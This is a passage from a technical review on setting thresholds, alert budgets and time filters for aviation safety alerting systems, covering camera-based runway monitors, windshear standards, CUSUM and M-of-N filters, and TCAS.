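Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly, including those where it correctly stays silent, so it differs from the PPV. The monitor in the 100,000-hour example is correct about 99.9% of the time and passes easily, even though 99% of its alerts are unnecessary.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a somewhat different set of 12 studies and measured the size of each benefit or harm, not just whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. All the harmful effects came from two studies by the same research group, and without those studies the line would not have crossed zero. Only one of the 12 studies was about air traffic control.

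They found no statistically reliable link between PPV and benefit. An aid with a PPV of only 23% helped people considerably in one visual search experiment, while an aid with a PPV of 56% did great harm in a simulated flying task. These studies differ in too many ways to show that PPV is unimportant, but they don't support a universal minimum of 70% for either accuracy or PPV.

### When a low predictive value is acceptable

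An alert with a PPV of 1% is still very informative. In the example, it raises the probability of a hazard from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. Whether the alert is useful depends on what the crew has to do next.

Suppose the crew responds to each alert by comparing the camera's position with another navigation source, which takes ten seconds. Checking a hundred unnecessary alerts would then take about 17 minutes per 100,000 flight hours, for a 99% chance of catching the hazard. If every alert required a missed approach instead, crews would fly a hundred unnecessary missed approaches for each one that was justified.

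The odds form of Bayes' rule also shows how much the check adds. If the other source disagrees with the camera in 99% of real errors and in 0.1% of other cases, a disagreement multiplies the odds by 990 again. This raises the odds of a real error from about 1:101 to nearly 10:1, a probability of about 91%. The calculation holds only if the check doesn't fail for the same reasons as the monitor, as a second camera looking into the same fog might.

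A crew can spend ten seconds checking an alert early in an approach, but may not have that long just above the runway. Where people can't check, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear orders to respond to every alert, whatever its PPV, if a miss would be much worse than an unnecessary response. They cite the usual procedure for the airborne collision avoidance system TCAS. Such a rule stops crews from ignoring alerts, but it also makes them carry out every unnecessary response in full, so the designer has to set an alert budget to limit how often that happens.

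## Setting the threshold from costs and an alert budget

If a runway monitor calculates a 3% chance of a dangerous position error, it should alert only if 3% meets a threshold chosen beforehand. Designers can set this threshold by comparing the consequences of a missed alert with those of an unnecessary one, or by limiting the number of unnecessary alerts.

### The expected-cost rule

Let a miss cost $C_M$ and an unnecessary alert cost $C_U$, in the same unit, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the hazard has probability $p$, an alert has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_U$, and silence has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. The alert is cheaper when

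$$(1-p)\,C_U < p\,C_M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_U}{C_U + C_M}$$

If a needless missed approach costs 1 unit and an undetected position error costs 99, the monitor should alert when the probability of a position error exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. At a probability of 3%, the expected cost is 2.97 units without an alert and 0.97 with one. If an alert only requires the crew to spend ten seconds checking another instrument, an unnecessary alert might cost 0.01 units, which lowers the threshold to about 0.01%.

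The derivation assumes that an alert always prevents the accident. If it works only a fraction $s$ of the time, $s\,C_M$ replaces $C_M$ in the formula. With $s = 0.5$, the 1% threshold rises to about 2%, because an alert that often comes too late is justified only by stronger evidence.

The rule also depends on calibration. If an overconfident monitor's logits are twice as large as they should be, which a temperature of 2 would correct, its predicted odds are the square of the true odds. A prediction of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) then corresponds to true odds of about 1 to 10.

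| Intended threshold | Intended cost ratio, miss to unnecessary alert | True probability when the alert comes | Cost ratio that would justify this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 25% | 3 |
| 1% | 99 | 9% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3% | 32 |

The same calibration fault does no harm at a threshold of 50% but a great deal at 0.1%, where the monitor does not alert until the hazard is about 30 times as probable as the designer intended. Safety alerts usually have low thresholds because missing a hazard is so much worse than a false alarm, so they are especially vulnerable to this fault.

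### The budget rule

It is hard to agree on how many unnecessary missed approaches are as bad as one crash. Designers can avoid the question by setting an alert budget, the most unnecessary alerts that a function may raise per flight hour or per flight. They then choose the threshold at which the function detects the most hazards without exceeding the budget.

The table below shows four possible thresholds for a hypothetical monitor, assuming a dangerous error occurs on one approach in 10,000. The last three columns give the expected cost per 10,000 approaches, with an unnecessary alert counted as 1 unit.

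| Threshold | Errors detected | Unnecessary alerts per 10,000 approaches | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 60% | 1 | 41 | 401 | 4,001 |
| High | 85% | 10 | 25 | 160 | 1,510 |
| Low | 95% | 100 | 105 | 150 | 600 |
| Lowest | 99% | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,010 | 1,100 |

A budget of 10 alerts selects the second row. Moving from the first row to the second adds 9 unnecessary alerts and catches 0.25 more errors, which is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 36 units. Moving to the third row is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 900. A designer who sets a budget of 10 is therefore acting as if a miss costs between 36 and 900 units, and should raise the budget if the actual cost is nearer 10,000.

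Both rules rank cases by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, alerting when this ratio exceeds a set value catches as many dangerous errors as an alert budget allows. The cost rule also sets such a value, but it changes with the base rate. At a cost ratio of 99, the likelihood ratio must exceed 101 when one approach in 10,000 has a dangerous error. In fog, with an error on one approach in 50, it must exceed only 0.5, so the monitor should alert unless the evidence is at least twice as likely with a good position as with a dangerous error. A fixed budget for unnecessary alerts on good approaches doesn't adjust to the base rate.

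### Alerting earlier or later

Engineers often plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of hazards detected against the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, for every possible threshold. Hansman recommends it in his MIT lecture slides, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, for internal faults such as an engine fire or low oil pressure. For traffic and terrain, the outcome also depends on where the aircraft goes next and how the pilot responds.

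Kuchar, in *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems*, a 1995 thesis, developed the system operating characteristic (SOC) curve for these hazards. Engineers simulate many possible futures from the aircraft's present state, first without an alert and then with an alert and an escape manoeuvre:

$$P(\text{unnecessary}) = 1 - P(\text{accident} \mid \text{no alert})$$

$$P(\text{successful}) = 1 - P(\text{accident} \mid \text{alert})$$

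An alert can be both unnecessary and successful, since the aircraft may escape from a danger that would have passed anyway. This invented example follows two aircraft on a collision course:

| Seconds to collision | Probability that an alert is unnecessary | Probability that an alert is successful | Reduction in collision risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 99.9% | 4.9 |
| 40 | 80% | 99.5% | 19.5 |
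| 25 | 40% | 97% | 57 |
| 15 | 10% | 60% | 50 |

The encounter starts at the top right of a plot with the probability of a successful alert on the vertical axis and the probability of an unnecessary alert on the horizontal axis. It moves left as the collision becomes more certain, then down as the time to avoid it runs out. The threshold determines where along this path the alert comes. An alert on the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, doesn't change the collision risk, and an alert below the diagonal increases it.

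*Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) illustrates the value of waiting with an aircraft flying towards a mountain. The aircraft will climb over the summit in one autopilot mode and hit the slope in the other. If the alerting system can wait until the two paths separate and still leave time to escape, it avoids an unnecessary alert without reducing safety. Real encounters rarely have such a clear branching point. A fixed threshold ignores the option of alerting later, but designers can include that option by optimising over a sequence of decisions.

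The curve depends on the escape manoeuvre as well as the detector. *Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) simulated one aircraft straying towards another as both landed on runways 2,500 feet apart. With the same alert settings and a two-second reaction time, pilots who only climbed had about 40 times as many collisions as those who turned away while climbing. The climb-only curve was hard to distinguish from having no alerting system.

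Carpenter and Kuchar's earlier design for parallel approaches, described in *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach* (1997), delayed each alert until the probability of a collision during the escape manoeuvre reached one in 1,000. In simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, about one in 250 blunders led to a collision, four times the intended risk. The calculated probability was wrong, as it is for a miscalibrated network. Adding altitude information for approaches simulated in three dimensions cut unnecessary alerts by almost 40% without changing the collision rate, whereas moving the threshold could only have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

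### Published limits

EASA's *Airborne Wind Shear Warning and Escape Guidance Systems (Reactive Type)* (2020) sets explicit limits on unnecessary alerts for windshear, an abrupt change in wind that can force an aircraft down near the ground. The standard covers systems that detect windshear once the aircraft has entered it. The probability of a false warning must be no more than 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Turbulence may cause at most one nuisance warning per 250 hours of system operation, which the standard equates to 3,000 flights. The same nuisance limit applies to cautions. 250 hours equals 3,000 flights if the system is active for five minutes per flight, around take-off and landing.

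The standard also allows different thresholds for different phases of flight. The lowest average shear intensity at which the system must alert is normally 0.105. It can be lowered to 0.090 on approach to give earlier alerts, and raised to 0.120 on take-off to reduce unwanted ones.

Satellite navigation has a comparable design figure. For LPV-200 approaches, the permitted rate is about one false alert per 1,000 hours on approach, or one in 25,000 approaches of 150 seconds each.

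Systems in service have done much better than the windshear limits require. Zweifel, in *Flight Experience with Windshear Detection*, reported on about 248,000 Piedmont Airlines flights with a Honeywell system. Pilots reported twelve alerts, of which half were valid, four were nuisance alerts and two were false alerts caused by a failed sensor and a failed computer. If the system had given as many unnecessary warnings as the present limits allow, and each flight had lasted an hour, there would have been about 108 unnecessary alerts, and only 5% of all alerts would have been valid. Zweifel, who worked for Honeywell, relied on busy crews to fill in a form, so the true number of unnecessary alerts may have been higher.

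A low average can also hide a local problem. Hammack describes a later Honeywell radar that looks for windshear ahead of the aircraft in *Understanding Airborne Windshear Detection Systems, Part Three*. It averaged about one unjustified alert per 100,000 take-offs and landings, a tenth of the permitted rate, but the rate was much higher at Kansai airport in Japan. This was because radar reflections from a large steel bridge looked almost identical to those from a windshear, mainly on calm days when the smooth sea reflected the beam. Engineers added a second, higher scan to check for falling rain. A learned runway detector could easily have a similar problem at one airport with unusual markings, and crews based there would get most of the alerts.

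### Sharing one budget

Each new monitor adds to the alerts a crew already receives. If ten functions each raise one unnecessary alert per 10,000 hours, the crew gets at most one per 1,000 hours, and fewer if two monitors react to the same harmless image. In Dario and colleagues' runway tests, the three monitors' separate availability costs added up to 37.5%, but the availability cost of running all three together was 31.1%.

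An equal split is rarely the best use of a budget. In this invented example, two monitors share four unnecessary alerts per 10,000 hours, and they detect different hazards that are equally costly to miss:

| Unnecessary alerts allowed to a monitor | Hazards detected by monitor A per million hours | Hazards detected by monitor B per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 72 | 18 |
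| 4 | 78 | 20 |

Giving each monitor two alerts would detect 75 hazards. Giving three to A and one to B would detect 82, more than any other split. The designer can find the best split by assigning each alert in turn to the monitor that would detect the most additional hazards with it. If the hazards aren't equally serious, the designer should weight the additional detections by the cost of a miss.

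### Showing that a monitor meets its budget

If unnecessary alerts occur independently at a rate $r$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours, engineers need enough hours for a monitor exactly at the limit to have only a 5% chance of raising none:

$$e^{-T/10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = 10{,}000 \times \ln 20 \approx 30{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

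The 30,000-hour test is nearly three and a half years of continuous operation. One unnecessary alert during the test raises the required time to about 47,000 hours, and two raise it to 63,000. A monitor that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true rate of unnecessary alerts is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without one. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

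If three monitors split the alert budget equally, each needs 90,000 alert-free hours when tested separately, but 30,000 hours are enough if engineers test the combined output. After each retraining, engineers can replay recorded flights through a monitor, which is much cheaper than flying again. The recordings have to include the conditions the monitor will operate in, because 30,000 alert-free hours in clear weather are weak evidence of how often it will alert in fog.

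A 30,000-hour test will probably contain no examples of a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 hours, so it provides almost no evidence about how often a monitor misses that hazard. Engineers need a separate collection of dangerous cases. Testing 59 such cases without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of them.

### A guaranteed miss rate from few examples

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, set the threshold from a smaller collection of examples, all of them situations that became unsafe. Their system predicts what will happen next and computes a safety score from the prediction, such as the distance to the nearest car. Engineers calculate this score for each example. In use, the system alerts the operator unless the new score is safer than nearly all the example scores.

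With 19 unsafe examples, for instance, it could stay silent only when the new score is safer than all 19. If the next unsafe situation is exchangeable with the examples (the condition for conformal prediction), it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the safest of the 20, so the miss rate is 5%. For $M$ unsafe examples and a setting $\varepsilon$, Luo and colleagues prove the slightly more cautious bound

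$$P(\text{no alert} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

They recommend about 30 examples for a 5% miss rate. Their formula for conventional methods gives about 600, but the exact calculation for a test without misses gives 59. Their method therefore needs about a half or a third as many examples as a conventional one, and its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over all the sets of examples that engineers might have collected. With 19 examples, about one set in seven would produce a system that misses more than 10% of unsafe situations.

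Luo and colleagues acknowledge that misses may also be correlated. They argue that this matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. It could matter to airlines and regulators for the same reason.

The method doesn't limit unnecessary alerts, which depend on how well the score separates safe situations from unsafe ones. In tests on recorded driving, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee and many set-ups alerted in fewer than 1% of safe situations. But at one decision a minute, a 1% rate would mean an unnecessary alert every 100 minutes. Stricter guarantees need more examples. With only 30 examples and a permitted miss rate of 1%, any method that relies on ranking the scores in this way must alert in at least 69% of safe situations.

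### Searching for thresholds under a cap

The budget rule also works for a system with several thresholds. Weiss, Staudacher and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Full-Flight Data Based Engine Fault Detection with Neural Networks*, trained networks on normal flights of one regional jet engine. The networks predicted measurements such as exhaust gas temperature, together with their variances. Fault detection then took three steps:

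1. The system ignores moments when the engine's settings were rare in the training data. The first flights were in summer, for example, so the networks had seen little use of anti-icing and predicted badly when it was on.
2. It divides the gap between measured and predicted values by the predicted standard deviation, smooths the result, and counts an outlier whenever it exceeds a threshold.
3. It reports a fault if the flight has more than a set number of outliers.

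Weiss and colleagues tried many combinations of the three thresholds and, for each cap on false detections, kept the one that found the most faults. With a cap of 0.5% of normal flights, the system found 2.8 times as many faults as a version without the first step, and it needed about one seventh as many outliers. Ignoring unfamiliar conditions removed many false detections, so the thresholds could be more sensitive under the same cap. However, the system can't detect faults during the periods it ignores.

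The 0.5% figure is weak evidence of a low false-detection rate because it comes from one false detection in 200 test flights, which is compatible with a true rate of more than 2%. The paper doesn't describe using separate flights to choose the thresholds, so the results may be optimistic. The faults were also simulated, by adding deviations to real recordings. Even a true rate of 0.5% would be fifteen times the windshear limit for nuisance warnings, though maintenance staff on the ground have more time to check an alert than a crew on approach.

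At that cap, the system needed an average of 7.9 minutes of faulty data to detect a fault during a 75-minute flight. It found fewer than 35% of the faults that began in the last quarter of the flight. *A Three-Dimensional Receiver Operator Characteristic Surface Diagnostic Metric* (Simon, 2010) adds detection delay as a third axis to the ROC curve, because filters that reduce false alarms also postpone detection. The designer sets a maximum acceptable delay, and any later detection counts as worthless.

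## Filtering frame-by-frame flags over time

A camera recording 30 frames a second captures 5,400 frames during a three-minute approach. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises about five false flags per approach, and at 1% it raises 54. Both exceed any reasonable alert budget, so designers add a persistence filter, which alerts the crew only when flags recur or last. The filter also delays true alerts, and it reduces false alerts only if the errors that cause false flags are brief.

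### Four filters

M-of-N voting stores the results for the last N frames and raises an alert if the monitor flagged at least M of them. Suppose a monitor flags each good frame with probability $p = 0.01$, independently of the other frames. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the probability that a given window of five frames contains enough flags is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k} \approx 10p^3 = 0.00001$$

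If a monitor alerts when at least three of the last five frames are flagged, and false flags occur independently in 1% of frames, about 0.001% of windows produce a false alert. When a real fault begins and the monitor flags every frame, the alert comes on the third frame, after about a tenth of a second. If the false flags come from an error that persists across frames, nearly every window with one flag has five, so the false alert rate stays at about 1%.

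Voting across frames doesn't help much when the monitor flags a large share of good frames. Dario and colleagues' three monitors together rejected 39% of the images on which their runway detector was right. Even if those rejections were independent, a rule that alerts when at least three of the last five frames are flagged would show an alert about 30% of the time.

A minimum-duration rule requires $k$ flags in a row, and one unflagged frame resets the count. If the monitor flags each frame with probability $q$, the average wait for an alert is

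$$\frac{q^{-k} - 1}{1 - q} \text{ frames}$$

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) uses this formula for a camera landing system flight-tested with the FAA. The system starts tracking a runway only after several consecutive detections. If it requires five and the network misses the runway in 5% of frames, the average wait is 5.8 frames, or nearly a second at the system's six frames per second.

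Exponential smoothing keeps a running average in which older frames count for less:

$$s_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)\, s_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 for a flagged frame and 0 otherwise, and the alert starts when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. If the monitor flags every frame after a fault begins, the alert starts after $\ln(1-h)/\ln(1-\lambda)$ frames, rounded up. With $h = 0.25$, the delay is 3 frames for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 15 frames for $\lambda = 0.02$.

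Cumulative sum (CUSUM) detection, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence for a change:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(x_t)}{f(x_t)}\right)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ give the probability of the observation in normal operation and during a fault, and the alert starts when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. If a monitor flags 1% of frames in normal operation and half of frames during a fault, each flagged frame adds $\ln(0.5/0.01) \approx 3.9$ to $S_t$ and each unflagged frame subtracts about 0.7. $S_t$ can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't make the detector slower to respond to a new fault.

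The table compares the four filters for this monitor, with independent frames at 30 a second.

| Filter | Average time between false alerts | Frames to alert if the monitor flags every bad frame | Average frames to alert if it flags half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1.6 hours | 3 | 7 |
| 3 in a row | 9.4 hours | 3 | 14 |
| Smoothing, $\lambda = 0.1$, $h = 0.25$ | About 1.5 hours | 3 | About 8 |
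| CUSUM, $b = 10$ | About 1.4 hours | 3 | 7 |

CUSUM's main advantage is that raising its threshold $b$ adds little delay. If frames are independent, the average time between false alerts is at least $e^b$ frames. Raising $b$ from 10 to 15 increases this lower bound from 12 minutes to 30 hours and adds only about three frames of delay.

The filters also differ on intermittent faults. Suppose the network jumps to the wrong runway for two frames in every ten, and the monitor flags exactly those frames. Neither the 3-of-5 rule nor the 3-in-a-row rule would ever raise an alert. Smoothing and CUSUM would both raise one on the second jump, because they keep some of the evidence from the first.

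### Errors that last

The times between false alerts in the table hold only if frames are independent, but consecutive frames of an approach are far from independent. Fog stays between the camera and the runway for many seconds. Glare from wet asphalt moves slowly through the image as the aircraft descends. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, it will probably do so again in the next frame, which shows nearly the same view. In *The missing link*, a paper on cars, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) distinguish errors caused by precipitation, which can be independent between frames, from those caused by a reflective surface, which persist.

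Some errors last only one frame. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a network can fail on one image and recover on an almost identical one. A filter removes these errors well, so the errors that get through are mostly longer-lasting ones.

If a network produces a spurious detection in 1% of frames, at random places in the image, the chance that five in a row land in the same hundredth of the image is at most $(0.01 \times 0.01)^5 = 10^{-20}$. The system still produced false detections in the flight tests, all of them real objects that the network mistook for a runway. Requiring more consecutive detections does little to remove such errors when the object stays in view. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to a lack of training data and to a threshold that favoured avoiding misses.

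*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that object-tracking software also typically treats detector errors as random and independent over time, but that these errors can be persistent enough to limit the benefit of tracking.

If the 1% of falsely flagged frames arrive in three-second bursts, a burst occurs every five minutes on average, and all four filters raise an alert on each one. The 3-of-5 rule then produces about 20 times as many false alerts as it would with independent flags.

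### Measuring persistence from recorded flights

Engineers can estimate how long errors last from recorded approaches for which they know the true position. They calculate the error $e_n$ in each frame and compare it with the error $t$ frames later. With $\bar e$ as the approach's average error and $N$ as its number of frames,

$$\hat c(t) = \frac{1}{N-t}\sum_{n} (e_n - \bar e)(e_{n+t} - \bar e), \qquad \hat\rho(t) = \frac{\hat c(t)}{\hat c(0)}$$

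The autocorrelation $\hat\rho(t)$ is 1 at $t = 0$ and falls towards zero as the errors become unrelated. Adding it up gives the integrated autocorrelation time, roughly how far apart two frames must be to count as independent:

$$\hat\tau = 1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{M} \hat\rho(t)$$

The sum stops at a cutoff $M$ of about five times $\hat\tau$, because the estimates for longer gaps are mostly noise.

Balduzzi and colleagues estimated how long errors stay correlated in the quantities that their network extracts from the runway image, such as the vanishing point. Averaged over the real approaches in the training set, the correlation times were between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds. On one approach to an airport outside the training set, they ranged from 0.6 to 6 seconds. At 30 frames a second, a three-minute approach has 5,400 frames, but with a typical correlation time of 3 seconds it contains only about 60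 independent errors. A 3-of-5 window at that frame rate covers only a sixth of a second.

Correlation between errors in successive frames undermines some of the calculations in Balduzzi and colleagues' report. With a 10% miss rate and independent frames, the chance of ten consecutive misses during five minutes of tracking is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. But ten frames last only 1.7 seconds at six frames a second. If misses persist as long as the measured errors do, a run of ten would not be unusual. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge assuming independence for simplicity and say that a complete assessment would have to include the correlation.

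Correlation also affects filters that smooth the position itself. At six frames a second, a correlation time of 3 seconds spans 18 frames, so the error of a long average is about $\sqrt{18} \approx 4$ times as large as the value calculated by treating frames as independent. A monitor that checks that calculated value would raise its alerts too late.

The formula subtracts each approach's average error, so an offset that lasts the whole approach, such as one from a camera that has slipped in its mount, doesn't count as correlation. One runway in the study had consistently biased errors of this kind, and Balduzzi and colleagues left it out of the error statistics behind their filter simulations. Engineers should look at the average error of each approach separately. They should also repeat the calculation on the monitor's flags, which may last for more or less time than the errors do.

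### How much delay the crew can afford

An aircraft flying at 140 knots down a three-degree slope descends about 3.8 metres per second. It reaches the ground in about 16 seconds from 200 feet and about 8 seconds from 100 feet.

A filter needs at least 6 seconds to collect three roughly independent errors that each persist for 3 seconds. That would use up the entire time to alert for an LPV-200 approach, before any display delay. If a fault began at 200 feet and the crew needed 5 seconds to recognise the alert and start a missed approach, the aircraft would be about 60 feet above the ground when they started it. If the fault began at 100 feet, the alert would come about 2 seconds before the aircraft reached the ground. Ten miles out, the same filter would be harmless and would prevent many unnecessary alerts.

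Designers should therefore base the filter on the time available. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) does this for road scenes when it decides which false or missing objects have lasted long enough to matter. It uses a critical reaction time of half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second, and applies a 10-of-15 rule. If flags occurred independently on 1% of frames, such a rule would produce one false alert in about 50 million years, which shows how unrealistic the assumption of independence is.

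The delay also has to include any time the system continues without new detections. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its tracker keeps tracking the vehicle through a few missed detections but drops it after nine in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. An alert issued only when the tracker drops the vehicle would leave five frames to respond, or a sixth of a second at 30 frames a second. In Salay and colleagues' general version of this approach, engineers work out which sequences of errors would cause a crash in each driving scenario. An equivalent analysis for landing would show how many bad frames the aircraft can tolerate at each height.

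Designers can reduce the conflict by filtering only the crew alert. The system can discard a flagged position immediately and continue briefly on inertial data, alerting the crew only if the flags pass the filter. Near the ground, designers can shorten the filter and accept more unnecessary missed approaches, or require a second source to confirm the fault.

Any filter will miss some real faults because they are too short. A position error that lasts for two frames usually does no harm, since the aircraft barely moves in that time, but it can if the autopilot acts on it. This is another reason to discard flagged frames at once. For traffic detection, a brief flag may be the only evidence of a small aircraft that the camera can see for just a few frames at a time.

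### Starting and stopping an alert

A filter with a single threshold can make an alert chatter, meaning that it switches on and off repeatedly. For example, Dario and colleagues' operational design domain ends at a path angle of 3.8 degrees. An aircraft descending close to that angle in light turbulence would keep crossing the limit, and each crossing could set off another chime.

Hysteresis prevents this with a stricter threshold for starting the alert than for keeping it on. For the path angle, the rule could be:

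1. If the alert is off, start it when the angle exceeds 3.8 degrees.
2. If the alert is on, keep it on for at least two seconds, so that the crew has time to read it.
3. After that, stop it when the angle falls below 3.6 degrees.

The gap between the thresholds for setting and clearing a flag should be larger than the signal's normal fluctuation. Traffic alerting software for remote pilots also uses hysteresis, while the collision avoidance system ACAS X discourages changes of advice by penalizing them.

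If the lower threshold is too low, the alert can latch, or stay on after the problem has gone. Suppose an alert starts when the smoothed flag rate reaches 0.5 and ends when the rate falls below 0.1. In light haze, the monitor may flag 15% of good frames, so an alert that began in thick fog would probably stay on for the rest of the approach.

CUSUM can also latch, because its sum keeps growing during a long fault. In the earlier example, a fault that lasts 10 seconds with a flag on every frame raises the sum to about 1,170. Each unflagged frame lowers it by only 0.7, so the sum would take nearly a minute to fall back below the threshold of 10. Resetting the sum to zero after each alert avoids this, but the detector would then raise a new alert every three frames, or ten times a second, during a continuing fault. The designer can instead cap the sum slightly above the threshold, or keep the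 reset but use CUSUM only to detect new faults, with a separate rule for ending the alert.

Latching can also be deliberate. If the camera position has been badly wrong at 300 feet and then seems to recover, there may not be enough time to confirm that it is reliable again, so keeping the alert on is safer.

### Sequential detection of unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have applied the same methods directly to out-of-distribution scores. In an early example, *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tested their detector on an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A network trained in light rain estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images. Heavier rain could cause errors of several metres and lead to a collision.

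Their detector used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and that usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. For each new image, it worked as follows:

1. It generated several reconstructions and measured how far each was from the original.
2. For each reconstruction, it calculated the share of held-out familiar images with an error at least as large. A small share means that the image is unusual.
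3. It combined these shares into one number $M_t$, which is large when many of them are small.
4. It updated the sum $S_t = \max(0,\, S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta)$, where $\delta$ keeps the sum from growing on familiar images, and raised an alarm above a threshold.

A second version used a faster network and combined the scores from a sliding window of 5 to 20 images. Cai and Koutsoukos kept the window short because consecutive images are correlated, and a score that accumulated over the whole drive would keep growing even on familiar images.

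In 200 simulated episodes, both versions detected the heavy rain in all 92 episodes that had it and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108, depending on the settings. Detection took 12 to 21 frames on average at 20 frames a second, during which a car at 95 km/h travels roughly 16 to 28 metres. The false-alarm result is weak evidence because the test covered so little driving. An episode shown in the paper lasts seven seconds, and 108 of that length amount to about 13 minutes, while an aviation alert budget allows perhaps one unnecessary alert in hundreds or thousands of hours.

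Newer methods account for errors that normally cluster in time. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied networks that predict where nearby vehicles will go. The prediction errors switched between a low-error mode, typical of steady traffic, and a high-error mode, typical of busy junctions. Their detector estimates the current mode from each error and keeps a separate CUSUM sum and threshold for each mode. In simulations where the modes persisted, the average detection delay was 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 for ordinary CUSUM. The average time between false alarms rose from about 1,200 to 2,200 steps, but at 30 steps a second that would still be only about 75 seconds. A landing system would need much higher thresholds, which would lengthen the delay.

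*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) also includes the switching in its description of normal behaviour. Its detector compares pairs of consecutive errors, in blocks of 50, with the pairs that occur in normal driving. It can therefore react when large errors begin to last longer than usual, even if they don't get larger. As the alarm threshold rises, the guaranteed time between false alarms grows exponentially, while the bound on the detection delay grows only linearly. On three driving datasets, the delay was 15% to 35% shorter than with earlier sequential detectors at a similar false-alarm rate. One reported delay is 17.5 steps, which is hard to reconcile with an algorithm that checks for an alarm only once every 50 steps.

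Both methods need the actual prediction error. A car can measure it shortly afterwards by observing where the other vehicles went, but a landing camera never receives the runway's true position in the image. Engineers would have to use a substitute, such as the residual from the geometric check or the difference between the camera's and the inertial unit's estimates. The detector would then miss any fault that doesn't affect the substitute, however long the fault lasts.

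### Monitoring the past, present and future

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, propose running monitors on three timescales at once. They argue that a well-designed system can survive a single wrong output, but that the longer a model keeps failing, the more time there is for another component to fail too. A present-time monitor checks each output against fixed limits. A near-past monitor checks a recent window for patterns, such as an output that has started to oscillate. A near-future monitor extrapolates the trend to predict when the output will cross a limit.

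For the runway camera, a present-time monitor could reject a frame whose corners don't fit the runway's geometry, and a near-past monitor could apply one of the filters above. A near-future monitor could help most with delay. If the bound on position error is 20 metres and growing by 2 metres a second, and the limit is 35 metres, the monitor could alert the crew 7 seconds before the bound reaches the limit. But a trend can reverse, so this monitor would also add unnecessary alerts.

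Kaakai and Raffi had results only for present-time monitors, which checked the brightness and blur of weld-inspection photographs at a car factory. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, those monitors caught at least 90% of the degraded images, but their false-alarm rate was still too high. The monitors for the near past and near future were still in development.

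## ACAS X: collision alerts optimised from probabilities

ACAS X is an existing cockpit alerting system that combines penalties for undesirable outcomes, probabilities and timing in a single calculation. Its version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, is the intended successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners have carried since the 1990s.

### TCAS and its fixed thresholds

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and estimates where those aircraft are. It gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory tells the pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory (RA) tells them to climb, descend, level off or keep their vertical speed within limits. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation, explains how TCAS arrives at an RA:

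1. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be. If the time and the distances are below fixed thresholds, it issues an RA. Above 42,000 feet, for example, the thresholds include 35 seconds and 800 feet of vertical separation.
2. It projects a climb and a descent, each beginning after a pilot reaction time of five seconds, and normally selects the direction that gives more vertical separation.
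3. In that direction, it selects the gentlest manoeuvre that still achieves a minimum separation, between 300 and 700 feet depending on altitude.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and the pilots follow its resolution advisories.

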